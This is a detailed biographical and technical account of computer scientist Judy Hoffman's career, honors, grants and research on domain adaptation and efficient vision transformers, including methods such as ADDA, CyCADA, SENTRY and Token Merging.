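# Judy Hoffman's career and research in computer vision

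## Posts, honors and dates in the career record

Judy Hoffman is a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from photographs and video. Much of her research is on domain adaptation, which aims to keep a vision model accurate on images that look different from the ones it learned from. She also works on reducing the computing time models need and on tools for finding where they fail. She received her doctorate from UC Berkeley in 2016, joined the faculty of the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in 2019, and has since moved to Irvine. Hoffman writes on her home page that she aims for AI systems that reliably benefit many kinds of people and uses, even when resources are limited.

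### Domain adaptation, by way of fog

Suppose a car has a vision model meant to mark every pedestrian in the camera image. Engineers train it on many street photographs taken in clear weather, in which people have already drawn boxes, called labels, around every pedestrian. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its boxes land close to the human ones. The model can come to rely on any visual regularity that helps, such as the crisp outline of a leg against the road or the hard shadow under a shoe. When the car drives into fog, outlines blur, colors fade towards gray and shadows vanish. The model starts to miss pedestrians because many of the cues it learned are gone.

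Researchers call each set of images with its own look a domain. The model learns from the source domain, here the clear-weather photographs. It must work on the target domain, the foggy photographs, which usually have few labels or none. A difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

Here x is an image and y is its correct labels. Training reduces the average error over pairs (x, y) from the source distribution, p_S(x, y), but the pedestrians' safety depends on the average error over the target distribution, p_T(x, y). A low error on new clear-weather photographs means a low error on the road if the two distributions are the same, but not necessarily if they differ, so a model with an excellent test score can perform badly in fog.

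The straightforward remedy is to photograph foggy streets and pay people to draw boxes again. That helps with fog, but somebody then has to repeat the work for snow, dusk and the next city. Hoffman described another difficulty in Georgia Tech's *Faculty Member Earns NSF CAREER Award for Computer Vision and AI Research*, an article about a grant she won in 2022. She said such conditions are rare by nature, so the core training data will not contain them and the system has to cope with them as they turn up.

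Domain adaptation takes less labeling. Engineers give the model foggy photographs with only a handful of boxes or none, and an algorithm uses them to adjust the model. Hoffman described the usual method to Georgia Tech as "trying to find pieces of this new scenario that match something" already seen, and she calls the matching pieces landmarks. In fog, a landmark might be the car directly ahead, close enough to look nearly as it does on a clear day. The model recognizes the car with confidence, and the algorithm uses that recognition to correct for how fog changes a car's appearance. The correction then helps the model recognize fainter and more distant things. But if the model mistakes a road sign for a pedestrian and the algorithm trains on that false match, the model gets worse, and this may be hard to notice without labels in the target domain.

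### From surgical robots to Berkeley's vision group

Before moving into computer vision, Hoffman worked as an undergraduate in the Berkeley laboratory of the roboticist Ken Goldberg, on robotics and a little on medical imaging for surgical robots. In 2021 she told CVPR Daily, a magazine for people attending the computer vision conference CVPR, that a collaboration with the University of California, San Francisco took her into clinical labs and let her meet patients. Her publication list includes a paper from this period on motion planning for robots, with Hoffman second of six authors and Goldberg last.

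Medical imaging held her attention, and she began her doctorate intending to do more of it. Early on she heard a talk about domain adaptation by Kate Saenko, then a postdoctoral researcher. She thought the problem was important and the area broad and open, so she chose it for her PhD. She had liked the medical work and told CVPR Daily that she would still be interested in returning to it, but she felt that working so close to one application limited the impact she could have in imaging, so she chose to work on the underlying technical problems.

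That is a recollection from about ten years later, and people tidy such stories, but the dates fit. Hoffman entered graduate school in August 2010, and *Complete C.V* (Hoffman, 2024) lists among her honors a best student paper award from a 2011 workshop on domain adaptation at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Her adviser was Trevor Darrell, who led a computer vision group at Berkeley. The university's thesis record and Hoffman's home page list only Darrell, but a biography on the site of the UG2 Challenge, a 2024 workshop, lists Saenko as a second adviser. The thesis record is presumably right about who her formal adviser was. But Saenko co-wrote ten of the fourteen refereed conference papers on Hoffman's CV from 2012 to 2016, so the workshop biography probably describes fairly how the work went.

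The university files Hoffman's thesis, *Adaptive Learning Algorithms for Transferable Visual Recognition*, under the name Judith Hoffman. To train a pedestrian detector, someone must mark every pedestrian in thousands or millions of images, and the detector still carries the biases of those images. Hoffman gives the example of a detector trained in Palo Alto that may do worse in Rome, and of one trained in sunshine that may fail in snow. She argues that building a separate specialized model for every case is too expensive or impossible, and proposes letting models share what they have learned. Training models on several tasks together can keep them from fitting quirks of the data, and a new task becomes quicker to learn when a model can reuse old information.

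The thesis applies this idea more widely than in the fog example. One part covers the classical case, in which the task stays the same but the look of the images changes. Other parts cover transferring information between visual tasks or between kinds of images, all with limited human labeling.

The dates below come from Hoffman's 2024 CV, except for the last row, which comes from her home page. The names of her postdoctoral supervisors come from the UG2 Challenge biography.

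| Dates | Post or degree | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | BS, electrical engineering and computer science | UC Berkeley |
| August 2010 – July 2016 | Research and teaching assistant; PhD 2016, under Trevor Darrell | UC Berkeley |
| May – August 2012 | Research intern, machine perception team | Google Research |
| August 2016 – June 2017 | Postdoctoral fellow, with Fei-Fei Li | Stanford University |
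| June 2017 – July 2018 | Postdoctoral fellow, with Alyosha Efros and Trevor Darrell | UC Berkeley |
| August 2018 – July 2019 | Visiting research scientist, computer vision team | Facebook AI Research |
| From August 2019 | Assistant professor, later associate professor | Georgia Tech |
| From January 2026 (as announced) | Associate professor | UC Irvine |

Other biographies agree with this order and differ only in small details. Several omit "visiting" from Hoffman's Facebook title, which makes a one-year post sound more permanent than it was. No published date settles when she was promoted at Georgia Tech, but it must have been late in her time there. She still gave her rank as assistant professor in November 2024, but called herself an associate professor by the time she announced the Irvine job.

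### Georgia Tech or Irvine

Hoffman announced on her home page that she would join UC Irvine as an associate professor in January 2026, but the same page still listed her Georgia Tech title, office and email address. The move may have been delayed or cancelled after she announced it.

Hoffman's move to UC Irvine went ahead. *Our people*, the staff page of the university's machine learning center, lists her as co-director with Stephan Mandt and places her in the computer science department. Her research grant has moved as well. A copy of the National Science Foundation (NSF) *CAREER* record on the funding site OpenGrants lists her as principal investigator and the University of California-Irvine as the institution. This is good evidence of the move, because NSF makes such awards to a university on behalf of a researcher, and an award does not normally change universities unless the researcher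 does.

Two items suggest that Hoffman is still at Georgia Tech, her former university, but both are weak evidence. One is Georgia Tech's profile page, *Judy Hoffman*, which still listed her as an assistant professor in May 2026. The text is clearly too old to show where she works now. It describes her as a Diversity and Inclusion Fellow, a role she dates to 2021–2022, its most recent award is from 2021, and it omits her promotion.

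The other, more recent item is *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer et al., 2026), an April 2026 paper on video for training robots, which lists Hoffman's affiliation as Georgia Tech. She is one of forty authors from eight institutions, and both lead authors are at Georgia Tech. Researchers commonly sign a paper with the university where they did the work, and a project of that size must have begun well before January, so one would expect this affiliation even if she had left on schedule.

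The month she started and her rank still rest on her own announcement, since UC Irvine's staff page gives neither.

### The honors, and who gave them

Hoffman's CV lists thirty-two entries under honors, including undergraduate scholarships and thank-you awards from students. The five most important are from her years at Georgia Tech, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The most recent honor is the Test of Time Award of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which she received in Vienna in July 2024. The award goes to work at least ten years old that has had a lasting impact, according to Georgia Tech's *Interactive Computing Faculty Earn Test of Time Awards for Impactful Research* (2024). The winning paper, *DeCAF* (2014), showed that image features a network learns on one large recognition task can be used for other tasks. Seven people share the prize.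 AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024) lists them as Jeffrey Donahue, Yangqing Jia, Oriol Vinyals, Hoffman, Ning Zhang, Eric Tzeng and Trevor Darrell. Hoffman, listed fourth, was a graduate student at the time of the paper, and she remembered Donahue, Zhang and Tzeng sitting near her in Berkeley's open-plan office.

The PAMI Young Researcher Award, which Hoffman received in 2023, is better evidence of her own standing. The technical committee on pattern analysis and machine intelligence (PAMI) at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, gives the award. The prize is only $3,000 and a plaque, but according to the IEEE PAMI Technical Committee's *PAMI Young Researcher Award* page, it is restricted to researchers within seven years of their PhD and recognizes a distinguished contribution to computer vision. CVPR (2023) announced two recipients that year, Hoffman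 and Christoph Feichtenhofer, her co-author on three papers from 2023 and 2024. Hoffman received her doctorate in 2016, so she was in her last year of eligibility. She was also helping to run the conference where the committee announced the prize, but the committee's own awards panel selects the recipients, not the conference's program chairs.

Hoffman's 2022 NSF CAREER award is both an honor and a grant, and it funds five years of research on vision systems that keep working as the world's appearance changes. NSF gives two general grounds for supporting the project, intellectual merit and broader impacts. Her proposal, *Vision Systems for an Evolving World*, addresses a problem close to that of her thesis, and both use the example of a driver who encounters snow for the first time.

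In 2021 Hoffman was one of five Samsung AI Researchers of the Year, with Diyi Yang, also of Georgia Tech, Jacob Andreas and Phillip Isola of MIT, and Yarin Gal of Oxford. Samsung had launched the awards a year earlier to discover rising AI researchers, and it gave no separate reason for choosing each winner (Samsung, 2021). According to the University of Illinois' notice, *Samsung AI Researcher of the Year Award* (2021), the award had an age limit of 35, paid $30,000 and allowed candidates to nominate themselves.

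Of Hoffman's awards, the 2020 NVIDIA award for a "female leader in computer vision" has the weakest support. It appears in her CV, her Georgia Tech profile and the biography for a 2023 CVPR workshop, *Talk by Dr. Judy Hoffman*. The profile and the workshop biography share most of their wording, so they probably come from one text that she supplied and count as one source. None of the three explains why NVIDIA chose her. There is no particular reason to doubt that she won the award, but the evidence for it comes from Hoffman herself, unlike the evidence for the Samsung and PAMI awards.

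A 2020 entry in Hoffman's CV places her among the hundred most cited machine learning researchers of the previous ten years, according to a ranking site she calls AiMiner. The biographies describe the same ranking as the hundred "most influential scholars". The CV's wording is more modest and more exact, because citations are just one rough measure of influence.

### Program chair of CVPR 2023

Hoffman also lists her role as a program chair of CVPR 2023 under honors, although the job mostly consists of running the review process. Program chairs appoint the senior reviewers, oversee who reads which submission, and are responsible for the final decisions on what is accepted. CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, is the main annual meeting in her field and draws more than 10,000 people each year. In computer science, such conferences fill much of the role that journals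 have in other fields, and having a paper accepted at one counts heavily towards jobs and promotions.

CVPR's *2023 Organizing Committee* page lists Hoffman as one of five program chairs, with Andreas Geiger of Tübingen, Ross Girshick of Facebook, Vladlen Koltun of Apple and Svetlana Lazebnik of Illinois. Together they handled more than 9,000 submissions. The appointment is a sign of trust from senior colleagues, some of whom knew her work at first hand. Fei-Fei Li, one of the four general chairs, had been her supervisor at Stanford. Saenko was also on the committee, as one of three chairs for broadening participation. Hoffman had taken up the same cause as a co-founder of Women in Computer Vision, which offers mentoring and travel money to women early in their careers.

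## Experiments on adapting vision models, 2011 to 2019

In 2011, when Hoffman won a student prize at a workshop on domain adaptation, most image classifiers had two separate parts. The first part was a program, written by hand, that turned each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, describing its edges and textures. The second part was a simple classifier that used those numbers to learn a boundary between categories such as chairs and keyboards. Within a few years, networks that learn their own features replaced this arrangement. Hoffman worked on adaptation before and after the change, so her early papers show how much an adaptation method still adds once the features improve.

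### A transformation learned with the classifier

In *Efficient Learning of Domain-invariant Image Representations*, Hoffman, Rodner and colleagues (2013) studied cases such as a source domain of Amazon product photographs and a target domain of webcam pictures from an office. Some existing methods corrected the classifier's decision boundary separately for each kind of object, so they could not correct it for objects without target labels. Another method, by Saenko, Darrell and Brian Kulis, learned one transformation for all objects, but chose it to make images of the same object similar, without considering the classifier that would use it.

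The 2013 method learns a single matrix W together with the classifier. Multiplying a target image's features x by W should move them to the correct side of the boundaries that separate the source images. Training minimizes

J = ½‖W‖² + Σₖ [ ½‖θₖ‖² + C_S · (source errors) + C_T · (errors on transformed target images) ]

θₖ describes the boundary for object k, and the constants C_S and C_T set how much each kind of error counts. The squared terms keep the parameters small, which limits overfitting. Minimizing J over all the variables at once is hard, so the algorithm alternates between fitting the boundaries with W fixed and fitting W with the boundaries fixed. Neither step can raise J, so the process converges, though perhaps not to the best solution. Because all objects share one W, a correction learned on chairs also applies to keyboards, even when keyboards have no target labels.

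The main test used ten kinds of object, four image collections and twelve pairings of source and target, with three labeled target images per object. Mean accuracy was 52.5%, against 40.0% for a classifier trained only on the source and 51.0% for the best competing method. A classifier trained only on the labeled target images reached 48.5%, so using the source as well added about four points. The text reports nine wins in twelve pairings, but the table shows eight. The method did worst between webcam and digital SLR pictures, which already look alike. It did much better on objects with no target labels, raising accuracy on them from 10.3% to 44.6% when going from Amazon to SLR pictures. Hoffman is the first of five authors, who include Saenko and Darrell.

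### DeCAF and the value of better features

In *DeCAF* (2013), Donahue, Jia and colleagues kept the existing adaptation methods but replaced the features. They started with a network trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a very large labeled collection, into 1,000 categories. They froze the network, used the activity of one of its last layers as features, and trained simple classifiers on them. The paper appeared at ICML in 2014 and was honored there a decade later.

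A classifier trained only on Amazon pictures and tested on webcam pictures, now with 31 kinds of object, scored 11.1% with the usual hand-designed features and 52.2% with the new DeCAF features, without any adaptation method. When a few target labels were added, Hoffman's 2013 transformation scored 37.7% with the old features, against 23.2% for simply pooling the source and target images. With DeCAF features, pooling scored 80.7% and her method 80.1%, so the better features had removed her method's advantage over pooling on this shift.

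The features also worked on other tasks. Combined with a method that locates body parts, they identified bird species with 65.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier system. They classified scenes with 40.9% accuracy, compared with 38.0%, although the network had learned to recognize only objects. As a control, the team gave the same network random weights, and its features did no better than hand-designed ones on a standard object recognition test. The gain therefore came from training on ImageNet and not just from the network's design.

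Hoffman, the fourth author, most likely contributed the adaptation experiment, which uses her earlier method, but the paper does not list each author's contributions.

### Domain-adversarial training in three steps

At 52.2% accuracy, the classifier still got nearly half the webcam pictures wrong. Domain-adversarial training uses unlabeled target images to change the features themselves. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict which domain an image came from based on its features. The network that produces the features then adjusts them until the discriminator can do no better than guess. "Adversarial" here refers to the two networks' opposing training objectives, not to resistance to deliberately altered images.

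Hoffman did not invent the approach alone. *A Review of Single-Source Deep Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation* (2020) puts the Domain-Adversarial Neural Network, by Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues, in the early stage of this line of work. In 2015 Eric Tzeng and Hoffman, with equal credit, published a variant called domain confusion. Two years later Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, compared the existing designs and tried a combination that nobody had tested. Their method, ADDA, has three steps:

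1. **Train on the source.** An encoder M_s turns each labeled source image into features, and a classifier C predicts the label. Both learn by minimizing −log(probability given to the correct label). M_s then stays fixed.
2. **Train a target encoder.** A new encoder M_t starts as a copy of M_s. The discriminator D outputs the probability that features came from the source. It minimizes −log D(M_s(x_s)) − log(1 − D(M_t(x_t))), averaged over source images x_s and target images x_t. In turn, M_t minimizes −log D(M_t(x_t)), which pushes its features towards ones that D takes for source features.
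3. **Reuse the classifier.** The prediction for a target image is C(M_t(x_t)).

The discriminator usually learns faster than M_t early in training, so the choice of loss for M_t matters. Suppose D gives a target image a probability of 0.01 of being from the source. In Ganin's version, the encoder minimizes log(1 − D), whose slope with respect to D's raw score is only 0.01 in size, so the encoder barely changes. The slope of −log D is 0.99 in size. Starting M_t as a copy of the source encoder also matters because, without target labels, M_t could otherwise learn features that the discriminator can't tell from source features but that no longer separate the classes.

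The team tested ADDA on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and on SVHN, a collection of digits from house numbers in Google Street View. The figures are percentages of target images classified correctly.

| Method | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.2 | 57.1 | 60.1 |
| Gradient reversal (Ganin) | 77.1 | 73.0 | 73.9 |
| Domain confusion (2015) | 79.1 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
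| CoGAN, which generates images | 91.2 | 89.1 | did not converge |
| ADDA | 89.4 | 90.1 | 76.0 |

ADDA roughly matched CoGAN with a much simpler model, and it also worked on the house numbers. In a harder test than digit recognition, Tzeng and colleagues adapted a model from color photographs of furniture and other indoor objects to depth images, which record distance. Accuracy rose from 13.9% to 21.1%, while a model trained on labeled depth images reached 46.8%. Accuracy on kitchen counters rose from 2.9% to 44.7%, but it fell for pillows and nightstands and stayed at zero for three classes that the unadapted model never recognized.

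### When the wrong classes line up

The discriminator in ADDA has no access to target labels. If M_t gives target cars the features of source bicycles, and target bicycles the features of source cars, the two sets of features can match perfectly while the classifier gets every car and bicycle wrong. This is the main objection to matching feature distributions. Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues raise it in *CyCADA* (2018), also using cars and bicycles as the example.

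Matching features across domains also causes errors when classes are more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose half the source digits are ones and half are sevens, but 90% of the target digits are ones. If the features match exactly and the classifier is perfect on the source, it must label half the target images as sevens. Only 10% are sevens, so at least 40% of its answers are wrong. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound on this kind of error in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls feature-matching algorithms "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ.

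The effect also appears in practice. According to the revised text of *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), Zhao's team trained on the same three collections of digits and saw target accuracy rise quickly, then fall, even as source accuracy kept improving. The fall was larger where the label proportions differed more. Matching the features class by class does not fully solve the problem either, because the overall distributions still differ if the classes come in different proportions, as *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) shows.

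### CyCADA translates the images first

CyCADA is Hoffman's best answer from this period to the mismatch of classes. She is first of eight authors, followed by Tzeng, with Saenko and Darrell also on the list. The method changes the source images themselves before it matches any features:

- **Image translation.** A network G redraws each source image in the style of the target domain, and a discriminator compares the results with real target images. The translated image keeps its original label, so a model can train on labeled images that look like the target.
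- **Cycle consistency.** A second translator, F, converts images back. Training penalizes the difference between x and F(G(x)), pixel by pixel, so G cannot discard the layout of the scene. The idea comes from CycleGAN, an image translation method whose lead author, Jun-Yan Zhu, was also on the CyCADA team.
- **Semantic consistency.** A classifier trained on the source labels each image before and after translation, and training penalizes a change of label.
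- **Feature alignment.** A final round of domain-adversarial training matches the features of translated source images to those of real target images.

Cycle consistency alone does not prevent images from changing class during translation. If G turns every printed 8 into a handwritten 1 and F turns it back, the original image is recovered perfectly, but the translated image has the wrong label. The semantic penalty is meant to prevent this, but it relies on a source classifier that makes mistakes on target-style images.

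Hoffman and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributed by removing it. When adapting from house numbers to MNIST, the unadapted model scored 67.1% and the full method 90.4%. Removing feature alignment lowered the score to 71.2%, so this older technique still accounted for much of the improvement. Removing image translation lowered the score to 83.8%, and keeping translation but removing cycle consistency lowered it further, to 75.7%.

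The full method's scores between MNIST and USPS, 95.6% and 96.5%, are also higher than ADDA's. But the CyCADA team trained on the full collections, while the ADDA team used samples of about 2,000 images, and CyCADA's unadapted baselines were also higher. The results on house numbers are therefore clearer evidence of progress.

### From a video game to German-style street scenes

The best-known CyCADA experiment, which resembles the example of the pedestrian in fog, adapted a model from video game images to real street photographs. A game engine can supply huge numbers of street images cheaply. The model trained on 24,966 labeled images from *Grand Theft Auto V*, the source domain, and 19,998 unlabeled photographs from Cityscapes, the target domain, which were taken mostly in German cities. It was tested on another 500 Cityscapes photographs, where it had to assign each pixel to one of 19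 classes.

Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels labeled correctly. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) gives each class equal weight. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the model and the human labeled as that class by the number that either did, then averages these ratios over the classes. The scores below are percentages from the earlier version of *CyCADA* (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2017), and the class columns show the ratio for each class before averaging.

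| Training | Road | Car | Person | Bicycle | mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game images only | 26.0 | 40.0 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 54.0 |
| CyCADA | 85.2 | 76.9 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 83.6 |
| Real images with labels | 96.4 | 89.4 | 65.6 | 65.1 | 60.3 | 93.1 |

The CyCADA paper describes its method as nearly closing the gap to a model trained on real labels. This is fair for pixel accuracy, which depends mostly on large things such as roads and buildings. Measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the method closed about 40% of the gap. The score for bicycles stayed at zero, which would be a serious failure in a self-driving car. The paper attributes this to the scarcity of bicycles in the game images.

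The translated images let people see what the method was doing. Colors became less vivid, the game's rough roads became smooth, and the translator tended to add a hood ornament at the bottom of the picture.

This experiment tests only part of CyCADA's answer to the objection, because the team left out semantic consistency for lack of memory to run all the networks at once. The 2018 version adds that swapped labels were not a major source of error in street scenes, where cycle consistency mattered more. That may well be right for this pair of domains, but it means semantic consistency was tested only on digits. No part of CyCADA corrects for class proportions that differ between domains, so the calculation with the ones and sevens still applies to its feature alignment.

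### Cars at Stanford, simulated houses at Facebook

During her postdoctoral year at Stanford, Hoffman studied a change of image source in a task with far more classes. In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Wild* (2017), Gebru, Hoffman and Li trained a model to identify 170 types of car from photographs on sales websites, then tested it on the small, blurry cars in Google Street View. Accuracy was 73.9% on new website photographs and 8.5% on Street View.

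They addressed this by using what types of car have in common. Street View may have no labeled picture of a 1998 Honda Accord sedan, but it will have other Hondas and other sedans. The model therefore predicts make and body type as well as the exact type, and training penalizes predictions that contradict each other. In the main test, the team used Street View labels for the 85 most common types, and accuracy on the other 85 rose from 4.1% to 19.1%. More than half of that gain came from the 2015 method by Tzeng and Hoffman, which reached 12.3% without the information on make and body type. The baseline was also unusually low, because a model trained on labels for only half the types overfits to them. Hoffman is the second of three authors.

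At Facebook, her research moved from recognizing objects to choosing actions based on camera images. *SplitNet* (Gordon, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) trained software agents to reach a given point inside simulated houses. Daniel Gordon led the work as an intern, and Hoffman is fourth of five authors. In SplitNet, one network learns to extract depth, surface angles and the agent's own motion from each image, and another learns to use the resulting features to choose which way to move. When the agent enters a new simulator, only the visual network changes.

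The score used, SPL, credits an agent for reaching the goal and takes off credit for detours; 1.0 is perfect. After training in 990 scenes from one simulator and then just ten from another, SplitNet scored 0.531. A conventional agent trained on all 61 scenes of the new simulator scored 0.521, though it reached the goal in 73% of attempts, compared with 68% for SplitNet. A conventional agent trained on the same 990 scenes and the same ten, which is a fairer comparison, scored 0.401. Updating SplitNet's movement network along with its visual one lowered its score to 0.400, which supports separating them.

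The task gives the agent the goal's direction and distance, so a high success rate is not necessarily due to vision. In another simulator, Gibson, an agent with no camera still reached the goal 82% of the time. Gordon and colleagues tested transfer only between simulators, as a step towards real robots.

### The people who recur

Hoffman did most of her work before 2019 with the Berkeley group, though not these two papers. Her CV lists twenty-three refereed conference papers from 2012 to 2019, of which Darrell co-wrote fourteen, Saenko twelve and Tzeng five. Hoffman is first author of ten and shares first authorship with Tzeng on the domain confusion paper. She continued to work with her former advisers after leaving Berkeley, and lists further papers with both Saenko and Darrell in 2020 and 2021.

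### The same test after large pretrained models

Recent systems have far exceeded all these scores. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, report an mIoU of 79.1 for adaptation from the same video game to Cityscapes, where CyCADA had 35.4. Most of the difference probably comes from current systems' use of vision foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large and varied image collections. One such model, trained further on labeled synthetic images without adaptation, reached 79.7, well above the 60.3 that Hoffman's team got in 2017 by training on labeled real images.

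DeCAF had already suggested that adaptation methods add less when the features are better. Englert and colleagues found that adaptation improved on plain training by 8 points when the source was the usual synthetic data, by only 2 points when it was stronger synthetic data, and not at all when it was varied real photographs.

Adaptation is still useful where labeled real images are scarce. It beat plain training in every test that started from synthetic images. *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) gained another 2.4 points by using more data, which had not helped older methods. With added labels for one sixteenth of the Cityscapes training images, its adaptation from synthetic data scored 85, the same as a model trained on all the labels.

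## Students, funding and research from Georgia Tech onward

Hoffman took on three doctoral students in fall 2019, her first semester at Georgia Tech, and her role changed from lead author to adviser. Her 2024 CV lists 33 refereed conference papers from 2020 to 2024. She is first author of none of them and last author of 17, the position that usually goes to the adviser in this field. Twenty of the 33 papers have at least one of those three students as an author.

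### The first three graduates, and who came after

Viraj Prabhu finished first, in late 2023, with a thesis titled *Towards Reliable Computer Vision Systems*. He worked on adapting models with few labels and finding where they fail, then joined Salesforce as a research scientist. Daniel Bolya, who worked mostly on making models faster, graduated in spring 2024 and went to Meta. Prithvijit Chattopadhyay, who studied how models trained on simulated images perform on real ones, finished in summer 2024 and went to NVIDIA. The Hoffman AI Lab's alumni page lists the same three employers, but only as each graduate's next step, so any of them may have moved since.

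Hoffman may have a fourth graduate, Stefan Stojanov, who finished in 2023. She includes him in her list of thesis committees, as a student she co-advised with Jim Rehg, but not in her list of graduates.

In November 2024 Hoffman had eight doctoral students. George Stoica, who joined in 2021, works on merging models. His *ZipIt!* combines networks trained on different tasks into one without further training. Simar Kareer, who joined in 2022, began with domain adaptation for video and now leads much of the robot work described below. Fiona Ryan, whom Hoffman advises jointly with Rehg, presented two papers at CVPR in 2025, one on recognizing where people are looking and one on personalized search. The others were Pratik Ramesh, Anh Ngoc Thai (also co-advised by Rehg), Sahil Khose, Bhavika Devnani and Mengqi Zhang.

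Kareer still listed Georgia Tech as his affiliation in April 2026. Georgia Tech (2025) featured Ryan among its students in July 2025, and the CV is the latest record of Stoica's position. It is unclear whether any of them followed Hoffman to Irvine.

Master's students and undergraduates also did much of the work. Two of Prabhu's three co-authors on *SENTRY*, explained below, were master's students, and the *ZipIt!* team included a master's student and an undergraduate. Several went on to doctorates, including Sriram Yenamandra at Stanford, Sruthi Sudhakar at Columbia and Bogi Ecsedi at Toronto. Khose and Devnani took their master's degrees with Hoffman and later started doctorates with her, Devnani after a job at Apple.

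### Who paid for what

The grants below come from the same CV. DARPA is the US military's agency for long-range research.

| Project | Funder | Total | Hoffman's share | Dates | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision systems for an evolving world (CAREER) | NSF | $589,854 | all | 2022–27 | Hoffman |
| Access to large vision models | NSF | $1,200,000 | $600,000 | 2024–28 | Hoffman |
| Transfer of autonomy (TANR2L) | DARPA | $4,227,717 | $618,000 | 2024–27 | Vishal Patel |
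| Learning with few labels (LEARN) | DARPA | $5,700,000 | $300,000 | 2019–23 | Trevor Darrell |
| Synthetic data for recognition | Army Research Laboratory | $1,500,000 | $382,331 | 2021–24 | Rama Chellappa |
| Safe autonomy | NASA | $7,938,730 | about $513,000 | 2020–24 | Abdollah Homaifar |
| Auditing models for bias | Cisco | $307,514 | about $154,000 | 2020–22 | Hoffman |
| Correlation bias | Cisco | $158,716 | all | 2022–23 | Hoffman |
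| Selective learning for adaptation | Google | $60,000 | all | 2022–23 | Hoffman |

Hoffman's research awards total about $21.7 million, but her share is about $3.4 million. DARPA and the Army supplied roughly 39% of that share and NSF 35%.

Darrell, her doctoral adviser, led the DARPA project on learning with few labels, which began in May 2019, three months before she started at Georgia Tech. Kate Saenko and Alyosha Efros also worked on it. So her Berkeley connections helped fund the new group. The later grants involve newer colleagues. Polo Chau of Georgia Tech worked with her on the first Cisco contract, and Chau and Celine Lin are her partners on the larger NSF grant, which is meant to make large vision models cheaper and easier to use for people with few resources.

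### SENTRY, or when to believe a prediction

The Google grant funded research on "selective learning", which addresses the problem that an algorithm trained on its own predictions also learns from its mistakes, such as a road sign it has labeled as a pedestrian.

One common adaptation method lowers the entropy of the model's predictions on target images. Entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. It is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets the same amount. Lowering entropy therefore makes the model more confident, which helps when its prediction is right but does harm when it is wrong.

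*SENTRY* (2020), which Prabhu led and Hoffman supervised as last author, adds a test that needs no labels. The algorithm runs the model on several altered copies of each target image. Training lowers the entropy for that image if the predictions agree and raises it if they disagree, so the method also uses the doubtful images.

Raising the entropy of a model's prediction often shifts it in the same direction as training with the correct label would, without using the label. If a model choosing between two classes gives 0.9 to the wrong one, training with the correct label would lower that number. Raising the entropy also lowers it, but only to 0.5, which removes the wrong class's lead without identifying the right class.

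Under this test, agreement identified correct predictions with 75–80% precision, so 20–25% of the images that passed had wrong predictions, and training made the model more confident in them. Disagreement identified incorrect predictions about equally well. The share of images that passed rose steadily during training. In one experiment with 40 kinds of object, *SENTRY* outperformed a competing method, InstaPBM, on 37. *SENTRY* adds only modest computation, because the altered copies need predictions but not the more demanding step of computing updates.

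Prabhu and Hoffman applied the idea to vision transformers in 2022. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and relates every token to every other in a step called attention. Their method, PACMAC, hides different patches instead of altering the whole image. It accepts an image for training if the model makes the same prediction for most of the partly hidden views, according to Georgia Tech's *New System for Image Object Recognition Modernizes How Computers Learn Independently*. DARPA and the Army Research Laboratory helped pay for the work.

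### Token Merging, or doing less work per image

Most of those tokens are redundant, since a dozen patches of blue sky carry little more information than one. Earlier methods saved time by deleting tokens, which loses information and usually requires retraining. *Token Merging* (2022), which Bolya led during an internship at Meta, instead combines similar tokens and works on models that have already been trained. Hoffman is the last of its six authors. The paper appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, which ranked it in its top 5%.

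In every layer, right after attention, the method does the following:

1. It deals the tokens alternately into two groups, A and B.
2. It links each token in A to the most similar token in B. To measure similarity it uses the tokens' "keys", short summaries that the attention step has already computed.
3. It keeps the r strongest links and merges each linked pair by averaging. A token that already stands for several patches gets more weight in the average.

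A merged token would normally count as one token in the next layer's attention, however many patches it represents. The method corrects this by adding log s to the token's attention score, where s is the number of patches in the token. Attention exponentiates the scores, and exp(score + log s) = s · exp(score), so a token made of three patches counts three times.

ViT-B/16, a standard medium-sized model, splits an image into 196 patches (14 × 14) and adds one token for the whole image, making 197 tokens. With r = 8, the method removes 8 tokens in each of the model's 12 layers, or 96 in total, leaving 101. On one graphics card, speed rose from 309 to 406 images per second, or 1.31 times, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.57% to 83.94%.

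Removing half the tokens makes the model only a third faster because the model removes them gradually, and the early layers still process nearly all of them. Averaged over the whole network, each layer processes about 149 tokens, 76% of the original number. If running time is proportional to the number of tokens, that predicts a speedup of 1.32, almost exactly the measured one.

Merging 16 tokens per layer nearly doubled the speed of the same model but lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points. The paper's main result, twice the speed for a loss of 0.2–0.3 points, applies to very large models processing large images. The largest model sped up from 4.7 to 9.8 images a second, while its accuracy fell from 88.55% to 88.25%. Bolya's team thinks that deeper networks do better because the change in each layer is more gradual. On video, the method increased speed by a factor of 2.2 with a loss of 0.2 points,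 and cut training time from an estimated 263 hours to 136.

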